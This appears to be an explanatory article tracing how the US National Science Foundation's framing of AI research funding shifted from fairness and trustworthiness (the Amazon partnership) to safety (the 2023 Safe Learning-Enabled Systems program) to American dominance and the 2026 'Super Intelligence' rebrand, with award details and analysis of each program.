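# How the US National Science Foundation's framing of AI research moved from trustworthiness to safety to American dominance

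## What did NSF mean by trustworthy AI between 2019 and 2022?

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent US government agency, created by Congress in 1950, that funds research and education in most fields of science and engineering. It operates no laboratories and works mainly by giving grants to universities and other organizations. In a call for proposals, NSF (2019) said it provided about a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions, received roughly 55,000 proposals a year and funded about 11,000. Most of its money for artificial intelligence (AI) goes through its Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE).

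Since 2019, NSF has changed how it frames AI research, that is, how it describes the research and why it says the country should pay for it. It first framed the research in terms of fairness and trustworthiness, later safety, and later still American leadership. This framing is separate from what NSF asks researchers to propose and from what it ends up funding.

### How a framing reaches a laboratory

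On February 11, 2019, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An executive order is a written instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. In this one, Trump told the heads of agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority when they drew up their budget proposals. Within 90 days of each year's appropriation, they also had to list the programs to which the priority would apply and estimate the spending on each. Trump named no sum, and an agency could presumably meet part of the demand by listing programs it already had.

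Congress can also start the process by passing a statute, and only Congress can supply the money. The president sends Congress a budget request, and Congress decides what to appropriate. NSF staff then write a solicitation, a formal call for proposals with a number such as NSF 19-571. The solicitation sets the topics, the size of the awards and any special conditions.

Proposals next go through merit review. A program officer reads each proposal, usually along with three to ten outside experts, and they judge whether it could advance knowledge (intellectual merit) and benefit society (broader impacts). With the experts' advice, the program officer makes a recommendation to a division director. If the director approves, a grants officer checks the business side and signs the award. NSF has committed nothing until then, and it can still terminate a signed award early, as it did with many in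 2025.

A framing starts to constrain research in the solicitation, where NSF can add review criteria that a director's speech cannot impose. In NSF's fairness program, for example, reviewers had to consider how well each proposal contributed to fairness.

### Trustworthy, fair, safe, aligned

Trustworthy AI is a loose umbrella term. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists study of NSF's grants, relied mostly on the definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Under that definition, a trustworthy system is reliable, safe, secure, accountable, transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, "with harmful bias managed".

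In NSF's programs, fairness means both the aim that AI systems not treat groups of people unjustly and the methods for measuring and correcting such treatment. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of control. Alignment is the part of safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system can meet one of these goals and fail another. For example, a lending model that does exactly what its bank intends can still be unfair, and a chatbot can help someone build a weapon even if it treats every group alike. Fairness and safety research share some methods. Researchers can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does, to look for either racial bias or unintended goals.

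In 2019 NSF used "trustworthy AI" to mean fairness, transparency, explainability and accountability, a narrower set of properties than the National Institute of Standards and Technology used. The word "safety" appears in the program summary of that year's fairness solicitation only as one of the benefits AI would bring, alongside economic growth and health. NSF first created a program for the safety of AI systems, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023.

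### The fairness program

The Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon shows most clearly what NSF then meant by trustworthy AI. Amazon announced the program in *Amazon and NSF Collaborate to Accelerate Fairness in AI Research* (Natarajan, 2019). Each partner was to commit up to $10 million over three years. NSF issued three solicitations: NSF 19-571 in 2019, NSF 20-566 in 2020 and NSF 21-585 in 2021.

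NSF justified the program by arguing that broad acceptance of AI depends on its trustworthiness, which depends on the ability to "ensure, assess, and ultimately demonstrate" that systems are fair, transparent, explainable and accountable. It argued that the funded research would supply that ability and so broaden acceptance, "helping the U.S. further capitalize on the potential of AI technologies".

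NSF therefore treated fairness mostly as a means to an end. In one sentence it valued fairness for its own sake, writing that the benefits of AI should be available to all segments of society. The rest of the argument depends on the first step, for which NSF offered no evidence in the summary. That step is open to doubt, because people adopt many products that nobody has shown to be fair. Anyone who cared only about the last step could drop the fairness research as soon as adoption looked assured without it.

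The first solicitation covered designing fairness into systems, explaining their decisions, finding and removing bias in data and algorithms, and building systems that support ethical decisions. NSF required the lead researcher to have computer science expertise and each team to describe how it would test or deploy its work in real systems. COSSA's *NSF Announces Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Amazon* pointed social scientists to the opportunities for psychology and cognitive science in the second call, which had proposals due on July 13, 2020.

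By the third call, NSF (2021) had added impartiality and inclusivity to its list of properties and "social biases" to its topics, and it now encouraged proposals from institutions that serve groups underrepresented in science. Much of this new wording may date from the second call, because NSF listed only a smaller budget range as a significant change from 2020. The third call kept the claim about capitalizing on AI.

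Henry Kautz, who directed the NSF division in charge, told Nextgov in *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that "we are still trying to understand fairness". He distinguished three senses of the term: a statistical one, in which some measure of a system's results should be consistent across groups; a social one, in which AI makes society more equal; and a technical one, concerned with accountability and what users need to know to trust a decision.

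Even the statistical sense splits. In the 2021 solicitation NSF mentioned two common measures, statistical parity and calibration, and warned that different measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a program labels young offenders as high or low risk, and that 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B will offend again. Statistical parity requires the program to label the same share *q* of each group high-risk. Calibration requires each label to mean the same thing in both groups, so that a fraction *h* of those labelled high-risk reoffend, and a fraction *l* of those labelled low-risk, whichever group they belong to. But a group's overall rate of reoffending is

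*qh* + (1 − *q*)*l*

If *q*, *h* and *l* were the same for both groups, the overall rates would be too, but they are 30 and 10 percent. Therefore, no program can satisfy both measures here, however good its data. NSF invited proofs of this kind in its solicitations. It also wrote that the choice between measures goes beyond technology and needs the views of policy makers, the justice system and others who work with the results.

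### What NSF paid for

NSF made 34 awards in all. It announced the first ten in March 2020 (Wright, 2020, *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI*). It named eleven more in a second announcement (NSF, 2021) and thirteen in a third (NSF, 2022). The last thirteen would share up to $9.5 million.

The total funding is harder to determine than the number of awards. NSF expected to spend $7.6 million on the first call and the same on the third, and it gave no total when it announced the 2021 awards. Amazon Science's announcement of the 2022 awards lists amounts for individual projects in the third cohort, but most are below the solicitation's $600,000 minimum, probably because they include only NSF's share. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* cautions that the budgets in the agency's award database leave out Amazon's part,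 so adding them up gives too low a total.

In one project, Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues at Duke University studied the treatment of critically ill patients at risk of seizures. They planned to match each treated patient in a hospital's records with similar untreated ones, which imitates a randomized trial, and then to fit small decision trees that a doctor could read and check. A University of Illinois team under Mark Hasegawa-Johnson worked on speech recognition, which is less accurate for people with regional or second-language accents and for people with some disabilities. The team proposed tests to show which groups a recognizer works poorly for, tests to find the speech sounds it gets wrong, and a training method to make it work equally well for every group in the data.

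At Bowling Green State University, Trent Buskirk and Kelly Murphy studied the scores that juvenile courts use to predict whether a young person will reoffend. They set out to generate explanations of the scores automatically, test whether young people and court staff understood them, and check whether the scores worked equally well for boys and girls. At Harvard, Yiling Chen and Ariel Procaccia were more skeptical of the field, starting from the observation that the usual fairness criteria can reduce the welfare of the groups they are meant to protect.

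None of these projects is alignment research in today's sense, though the Duke and Bowling Green ones share its focus on decisions that a person can inspect.

The program was also small. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that NSF's dedicated programs on trustworthiness received about $20 million a year, against nearly $800 million for AI research as a whole. To see how the rest was spent, its analysts drew a random sample of 100 CISE grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, removed those that were not about AI, and sorted the others by title and abstract. Roughly 10 to 15 percent of the AI money went to projects mainly about trustworthiness, with no clear trend over the five years. Robustness and safety, counted together, received about 6 percent, and fairness and interpretability about 2 percent each. Privacy was the only one of these research areas that grew markedly.

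With samples of that size, a figure of 2 percent may rest on one or two grants a year, and the analysts warned that sorting the grants was a matter of judgment. Still, NSF seems to have spent about three times as much on making systems reliable as on making them fair during the years when it talked most about fairness.

### The dispute over Amazon

Critics objected before the first proposals were submitted. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Nature* that technology companies were working to shape the debate on AI ethics in their own favor, and that research on fairness should be publicly funded, peer-reviewed and open to civil society. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* reported the commentary and NSF's answer to it. Packt Hub, a technology publisher's blog, quoted Nic Weber of the University of Washington in its report on the new program. Weber asked why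 Amazon got to put its logo on a national solicitation for "a paltry $7.6 million" while making billions from AI that Weber called demonstrably unfair.

NSF replied by email that Amazon would play no role in selecting awards, and that the research would produce open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible publications. The solicitation likewise barred Amazon from taking part in the review or observing it. Amazon could see summary numbers, such as how many proposals had come in, but not the proposals themselves. In 2021 NSF added that people who worked for Amazon could join a proposal only if their main job was elsewhere and they took part in that role.

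The company was more involved after selection. It paid its share through separate agreements with the universities, and it could require reports, calls and site visits. Like NSF, it received a free, non-exclusive license to inventions from the joint awards. Its researchers could advise a project only if the award holder agreed.

NSF's answer deals well with the suspicion that Amazon would favor researchers it liked, but less well with Benkler's complaint about who sets the agenda. A company that sells speech and face recognition was paying for half of a federal program on bias in such systems, and researchers who hoped for later grants had some reason to keep it happy. Nothing in the program's published record shows that any of them softened their work. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF defended the arrangement by arguing that companies have the data, the computing power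 and the knowledge of how AI behaves in use.

### Leadership was there from the start

NSF opened its email about Benkler on a different theme, writing that its partnerships with industry were about "ensuring American leadership in science and engineering research". Trump's February 2019 order had already made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's leading position in AI. The fourth of the order's five principles covered public trust, civil liberties and privacy, and presented them as a way "to fully realize the potential of AI technologies".

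France Córdova, then NSF's director, welcomed the order in NSF's *Statement on executive order to maintain American leadership in artificial intelligence*. She called the initiative critically important to American leadership and credited NSF's past funding with having "helped the U.S. capitalize on the full potential" of AI. Within about six weeks, NSF used almost the same phrase in the fairness solicitation. In the solicitation's introduction, NSF traced the idea to a 2017 report by the National Academies and the Royal Society and to a 2018 workshop on fairness in machine learning, so the similar wording does not show that the order produced the program. But NSF evidently saw no conflict between the leadership and fairness framings, and used leadership to help justify fairness.

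Congress tied trustworthy AI more closely to American leadership. *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), a summary by the Democrats on the House science committee, describes their bill as a way to put the country ahead of all others in developing and using "trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The Act became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto. LexBlog lists continued American leadership in AI research as the Act's first purpose and leading the world in trustworthy AI as its second.

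The Act matters for what came later because a president cannot revoke a statute. Section 5401, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, obliges NSF's director to fund AI research, including in areas that "will contribute to the development and deployment of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress also recorded its view that AI research can carry ethical, social, safety and security risks from the earliest stage, and told NSF to report on whether applicants should have to submit an ethics or risk statement.

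This duty is binding but requires little of NSF. Congress authorized $868 million for the agency's AI work in fiscal 2021, rising to about $1.06 billion in fiscal 2025. But an authorization only permits an appropriation, and Congress reserved none of these sums for trustworthy AI. It also didn't define the term in that section, so a director could claim to comply by funding only research on fairness or only research on systems that resist attack.

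## How did safety become a category of NSF funding in 2023?

NSF created a program dedicated to safety on February 27, 2023, when it posted *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), solicitation NSF 23-562. NSF uses "learning-enabled system" to mean a system that contains machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car. It offered $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024, and expected to make about nine awards a year. Smaller "foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and "synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over up to four. Proposals were due May 26, 2023, and January 16, 2024.

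Like the fairness program with Amazon, this one had outside funding. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total, and listed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". In the solicitation, NSF argued more generally that safety was becoming more important because AI systems were growing, gaining capabilities and entering high-stakes settings.

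Unlike Amazon, the two philanthropies could observe the review of proposals and see panel summaries and unsigned reviews. NSF also planned to share the grantees' reports with them. But NSF alone made the award decisions, and the partners' employees could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

### What NSF asked for

Researchers usually test a machine-learning system on a fixed set of examples, and NSF argued that this gives only limited assurance. If a system passes all *n* tests drawn at random from some range of situations, one can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate in that range is below 3/*n*, or 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 tests. But the calculation doesn't cover situations outside the range, such as a kind of accident no one thought to include. NSF therefore wanted systems that were robust to extreme events, and ways to monitor them for hazards and unsafe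 behavior after deployment.

NSF conceded that verifying a system's safety for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". Applicants could instead generate test data from environments that were realistic "yet appropriately pessimistic". They still had to define end-to-end safety precisely for their system, state which assumptions about the environment it depended on, and plan how to provide rigorous evidence of safety, by experiment or mathematical proof. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

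To enforce these terms, NSF required each proposal to have separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the validation. NSF would return a proposal without review if any section was missing, and reviewers judged all four sections in addition to applying the usual merit criteria.

Parts of the solicitation come close to alignment research. NSF counted "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviors that developers must prevent, which is a fair description of what a misaligned system does. It also wrote that safety might require reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behavior that external testing would miss. And it welcomed work on general-purpose models that other developers adapt to many uses, which include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

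NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. That seems to rule out most work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy, which made it harder to relabel ordinary machine-learning research as safety research.

### Who got the money

NSF announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, on October 31, 2023. Judging by NSF's short summaries, seven concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other control engineering. Two more develop general methods, one for detecting data unlike what a system has processed before and one for making reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) safer.

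The other two concern generative AI and are the closest to alignment. A Harvard team planned checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, with theoretical assurances that the systems would behave as intended. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to assess and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences, such as text. NSF expected their work to help "align AI systems with human values and societal norms" and to prevent bias and discrimination.

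The University of Pennsylvania had a leading role in two of the robotics projects. Nikolai Matni, who leads the foundation project with George Pappas, explained it in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023). Before deployment, the researchers train a robot under varied and deliberately difficult conditions to prepare it for problems they can foresee. During deployment, the robot watches for situations unlike its training and balances staying safe against learning more about them. The researchers then use the new data in the next round of design.

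They also want a theory of which data matter most for safety. A four-legged robot learns much more about slipping from one step onto a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni said, as long as the robot eventually succeeds in its environment. That is sensible when testing a search-and-rescue robot, but the approach would work poorly for a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

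The ASSET Center, Penn Engineering's center for trustworthy AI, carried a companion article on the synergy project. In the project, Rajeev Alur and three colleagues would train a robot to cook pasta and set a table. The researchers write a logical specification of what the robot must do, in what order, and what it must avoid. They add visual examples so that the robot can tell whether water is boiling or spilling, and use the specification and examples to guide its learning. The robot also checks its own work, and the researchers construct situations in which it is likely to fail, so that it fails in the laboratory first.

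NSF does not appear to have published a similar list for the second round. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, shows two grants that began in October 2024 in its listing *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University is studying how to test and repair the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech is combining learning methods that use an explicit model of the environment with methods that do not. The Georgia Tech grant's abstract repeats a long sentence from NSF's solicitation almost word for word, with "high-stakes" changed to "complex".

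A website of this kind would naturally list the grants closest to robotics, but the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting that Alur organized at Penn in February 2025, describes both rounds similarly. Most of the program's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification. The organizers thought perspectives from language processing and machine-learning theory were missing, so they invited researchers from those fields. If Open Philanthropy hoped for research aimed directly at the risks of advanced AI, it got rather little for its $5 million, though some of the methods may apply to those risks.

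### The case for and against guarantees

One explanation for this pattern is that NSF's terms suited systems simple enough to specify. Engineers can say quite exactly what a collision-avoidance system for drones must never do, and researchers have long used one such family of neural networks to test their verification tools. These tools can also check local robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. For a network *f*, a given input *x* and a small distance *ε*, the condition is

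*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

If *x* is a photograph, the distance might be the largest change to any pixel. But that condition captures little of what goes wrong on a road. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* notes that the practical disturbances there are things like rain and fog. Writing a condition for a chatbot is harder, because whether an answer is dangerous depends on its meaning and on who is asking, and no one has a formula for that. The report says that formal verification often cannot deal with such properties, and that strong bounds on the behavior of large language models are difficult to achieve in practice. An applicant who wanted to find out whether language models deceive their users would have struggled to write the required safety plan.

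Guarantees that hold only with some probability are easier to obtain, but they rest on assumptions about the inputs and can miss rare events. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail 1,000 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day.

The argument for requiring guarantees is that a precise claim can be tested and found wrong. Developers who never define "safe" can reinterpret the word after each failure, and those who don't state their assumptions can blame the environment. NSF's terms were also looser than "guarantee" suggests, because it accepted empirical definitions of safety and did not require proofs. The Harvard and UCLA–Illinois teams were able to meet those terms with projects on generative AI. The workshop participants also argued that companies give safety less priority because its value is hard to monetize, so public funders should give it more.

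The terms may not be the main cause of the pattern, either. Control engineers already had a tradition of guarantees and may have submitted more proposals, which outsiders cannot check without knowing what NSF rejected. The objection still has force because this was NSF's only program dedicated to AI safety. NSF could have kept its requirements for cars and robots and added a track for systems whose safety no one can yet define. In 2025, the workshop participants' first example of an open research question was how to define safety in a way that fits the context and still allows analysis.

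### What the executive order added

NSF's safety program predates Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. NSF announced its first safety awards the day after the signing, but it had posted the solicitation eight months earlier, and the first proposals had come in by the end of May.

Most of what Biden's executive order asked of NSF concerned matters other than safety (Federal Register, 2023). Within 90 days, the agency had to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing power, data, models and training. Within 150 days, it had to fund at least one Regional Innovation Engine, a partnership to develop a regional economy, that prioritized AI. Within 540 days, it had to establish at least four AI research institutes in addition to the existing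 25. Biden also told NSF to prioritize AI education and to set up a privacy research network with the Department of Energy. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these tasks mentions alignment. The task closest to safety research was helping the Departments of Commerce and Energy provide test beds for AI systems, and NSF later invited proposals for grants to plan such test beds. Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind the safety program, told reporters that the new institutes would cover astronomy, materials science and "strengthening AI more broadly", according to MeriTalk.

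The research resource helped some safety researchers. NSF launched the pilot on time, as a general service with separate parts for open research, sensitive data, software and teaching. Drexel Magazine's *Guardrails for AI Technology* lists five goals for the first projects, announced in May 2024, including testing AI systems, making models more interpretable, reducing their vulnerability to attack and aligning AI with societal values. A Drexel project in this group used brain-inspired algorithms to make large language models more transparent and easier to oversee.

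### Did safety replace trustworthiness?

Safety replaced fairness in NSF's funding to some extent. NSF announced its last fairness awards with Amazon in 2022 and its first safety awards in 2023, and the two programs were roughly similar in size. But the fairness program had completed its three planned calls, and NSF was separately putting more money into trustworthy AI.

On May 4, 2023, while researchers were still writing their safety proposals, NSF and other funders announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes. Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new national AI research institutes* lists "ethical and trustworthy AI systems and technologies" among the aims. The University of Maryland (2023) announced that it would lead one of them, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), with a $20 million award. That was as much as NSF offered in both rounds of the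 safety program.

TRAILS's *On a Mission* describes the institute's purpose as a shift from AI driven mainly by technological innovation to AI driven by ethics, human rights and feedback from communities "whose voices have previously been marginalized". Its members include social scientists and legal scholars. In its fourth round of seed grants, TRAILS gave about $515,000 to five projects, on questions such as how to measure people's trust in AI and how to restore it after a failure. An engineer can show that a robot meets its specification without addressing ethics, human rights, community feedback or trust.

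NSF's staff treated safety as one part of a wider effort. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2024 presentation to NSF's governing board, DeBlanc-Knowles and Littman (2024) named "advancing trustworthy AI" as one of the agency's main lines of investment. Among the efforts to deal with AI's risks and impacts, they listed the safety program, TRAILS and reducing bias.

The safety program also mixed the two subjects. Littman used bridges and airplanes as examples when he explained the program to Federal News Network, but he also warned about biased training data. The outlet gave the example of face recognition, saying that 120 faces with an even spread of skin tones make better training data than 10,000 white faces. One of the first safety grants, for assessing autonomous systems, included a promise of priority consideration and mentoring for students from underrepresented minority groups,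 according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

NSF funded more than $800 million of AI-related work in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF to Launch National AI Research Resource Pilot in January*. The first safety awards came to less than 1.4 percent of that amount, and philanthropists paid for part of them. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated that about 6 percent of NSF's AI money went to robustness and safety between 2018 and 2022. If that share held, NSF was already spending nearly $50 million a year on such research before it had a program with safety in its name, and the new awards increased that spending by at most about a quarter.

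## How has NSF described its AI funding since January 2025?

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Executive Order 14148 revoked it along with other orders and actions he called harmful, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His 2019 order had also used the verbs "sustain" and "enhance", but about the country's leadership. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and told them to identify actions agencies had taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or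 rescind them. Unlike Biden, he gave NSF no tasks of its own.

Trump also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In July 2025 he barred the federal government from using models that include such biases or agendas, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). NSF's fairness program had dealt with a different kind of bias, such as a speech recognizer that works worse for people with some accents, which an engineer can correct without any ideology. But "social agendas" is vague, and a cautious applicant might leave the word "bias" out of a proposal.

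### From leadership to dominance

The White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan's recommendations, which do not bind Congress, include funding research on interpretability. In a later summary, the White House said the plan aimed to remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead in this key technology".

NSF took up this language within a week. On July 29 it announced $100 million for AI research institutes "to secure American leadership in AI". It said the funding fit the Action Plan, which it described as an initiative to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", the words of Trump's January order. The announcement does not contain the word "trustworthy", which Congress had tied to American leadership in the 2020 Act. In its review of 2025, NSF wrote of cementing "U.S. dominance in artificial intelligence".

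NSF also began to present itself more openly as carrying out the president's program. Brian Stone, the chief of staff performing the duties of the director, wrote in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* that NSF was proud to join other agencies in advancing the administration's AI priorities. The statement was about the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in scientific research. On September 10, 2026, Stone tied NSF's research to economic competitiveness, national security and quality of life in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*. He listed "harnessing AI to accelerate discovery" among the agency's new directions. In that phrase AI is a tool for other sciences, whereas the fairness and safety programs had treated it as something to study and correct.

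The administration justifies this framing mainly by arguing that a lead in AI brings other advantages. In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, December 2025), Trump wrote that such a lead would promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". He described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Rules like Biden's harm the country if they slow American companies without making their systems safer.

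Leadership is a relative aim, so a country can achieve it with systems that nobody knows how to control, as long as other countries' systems are weaker. Whether a system is safe doesn't depend on how it compares with others. Supporters of the leadership framing could argue, plausibly, that the leading country has the most influence over how others build AI, but this only helps if that country also funds safety research.

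The framing is also a poor guide to what the government does. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, resembled tasks in the Biden order he had revoked. The newer order expands voluntary oversight of advanced models on national security grounds but does not require licenses.

### Did the institutes change, or only their description?

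The institutes that NSF announced in July 2025 offer a way to test this on NSF's own funding, because NSF had issued a call for such institutes two years earlier. NSF posted that solicitation, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (NSF 23-610), on August 1, 2023, three months before Biden signed his order. Each institute would receive $16 million to $20 million over four to five years. NSF planned up to two institutes for astronomy in fiscal 2024, then one for materials research and at least two for a theme called "Strengthening AI" in fiscal 2025.

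As far as the documents show, only some of the 2025 awards came from this call. NSF named five institutes and a hub to connect the whole network, but did not name the solicitation behind them. Two of the five are new and fit the 2023 themes: the AI-Materials Institute at Cornell University and the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA) at Brown University. NSF also named Intel and Capital One as partners in 2025, which matches the call's plan for Intel to help pay for the materials theme and Capital One for an institute under Strengthening AI.

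The other three institutes, at the University of Texas at Austin, the University of Colorado at Boulder and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, date from 2020, and NSF was funding their next phase. They work, respectively, on the foundations of machine learning, AI that helps groups of students learn, and the design of molecules. NSF probably didn't fund them through the call, so a fair comparison has to use only Cornell and Brown. The call and the announcement both give a total of $100 million, but this seems to be a coincidence, because the call's total included the astronomy institutes and the 2025 announcement has none.

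NSF's Strengthening AI came closer to alignment research than almost anything in the agency's dedicated safety program. NSF observed that large models were spreading into everyday use but were not always reliable and often could not justify their behavior in terms people understand. It wanted systems that were "reliable and aligned with human intentions and ethical considerations".

The first was grounding, meaning that a system should understand the concepts it uses, including its own risks and limitations. The second was instructibility. Experiments had to show that the system changes its behavior appropriately when people, even non-experts, give it feedback. The third was alignment. NSF wanted researchers to judge systems by how well their operations matched objective truths, societal expectations and human intentions, and it required "rigorous plans to evaluate this capability". NSF was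 unlikely to fund a proposal that didn't promise progress on all three goals. It also ruled out proposals that relied mainly on bigger models and more data, unless applicants gave a compelling reason to expect breakthroughs on the three goals.

This definition of alignment is so broad that a chatbot that gets a date wrong would count as misaligned. Its standards can also conflict, because a system that does exactly what its user intends may violate what society expects. NSF made alignment a condition of funding but did not say which standard should prevail.

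In the 2025 announcement, NSF described ARIA in one sentence, saying the institute will speed up the development of assistants that are "safer, more effective" and better at adapting to each user. "Safer" is roughly what remains of alignment, and adapting to users resembles instructibility. NSF did not mention alignment as a research goal, and used the word "aligns" only to say that the investment fits the White House's plan.

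Cornell's institute matches the earlier call more closely. In 2023 NSF asked for ways to combine simulations, experimental results and other materials data, and suggested sustainability as one societal challenge to address. In 2025 NSF said the institute would build an online portal linking large language models with experimental data, simulations, images and scientific papers to find materials for "energy, sustainability and quantum technologies".

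In the call's introduction, NSF also wrote that long-term investment would enable the United States "to maintain global leadership in" AI, but this came at the end of a passage that discussed transparency, security and control. Among the fields it suggested for the Strengthening AI institutes, NSF listed the environment first and the country's economic security last. It also asked institutes to broaden participation by groups underrepresented in science. In the 2025 announcement, NSF put leadership in the headline and wrote about an "AI-ready workforce" instead of underrepresented groups. All that remained of the more general aims was a promise that AI would serve "the public good".

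The dates suggest that the research itself changed much less than NSF's descriptions of it. Full proposals for the materials and Strengthening AI themes were due on May 17, 2024, eight months before Trump took office, so the applicants wrote their plans for the 2023 call. NSF could still have picked different winners after January 2025 or asked the winners to change their plans, and outsiders cannot rule that out without seeing the rejected proposals. But NSF's 2025 descriptions of the two new institutes are consistent with the 2023 call.

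NSF may have funded fewer institutes under Strengthening AI than it planned. It had planned at least two, and ARIA is the only new one in the announcement that fits the theme, though the Texas institute's plan to improve the reliability of models partly overlaps with it. NSF had said its plans depended on available funds, and it gave no reason for the difference.

### Artificial intelligence becomes "Super Intelligence"

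On September 22, 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI needed a new name. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported that official documents would call AI "super intelligence". Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super" and "superior". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

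A week after the speech, on September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

The order renames artificial intelligence "SI" but keeps the existing definition in federal law, a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Dickey called the immediate change linguistic and warned that organizations would have to manage two sets of terms for the same systems.

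NSF partly complied with the order. At the top of its *Super Intelligence* web page, the agency says it "is working to update its communications" as the order directs. It adds that it "has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s" and now invests over $700 million a year. The National AI Research Institutes and the National AI Research Resource pilot still have "AI" in their names, and the page's "Find funding in SI" link runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

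Other agencies also use both "AI" and "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in the Newsweek article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied with the rebrand but that both terms appeared on the websites of major departments. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its program to secure the AI supply chain, a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their descriptions.

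Some officials at least appear to take the rebranding of AI as "super intelligence" seriously. On November 13, 2026, while a suspected telecommunications failure grounded flights across the country, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin answered. In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) wrote that Mullin almost seemed to be joking. According to Giella, Trump has called people who keep using the term "AI" "the enemy".

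### What the new name obscures

"Superintelligence" was already in use before the order, usually for a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the president as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". The order's definition of Super Intelligence covers spam filters and the programs that researchers wrote with NSF grants in the 1960s, none of which are superintelligent in the usual sense.

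Safety researchers need the narrower meaning because people may be unable to check the plans of a system that understands the subject far better than they do, or to stop it if it pursues the wrong aim. With a spam filter, they can check its work by reading the messages it blocks. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people.

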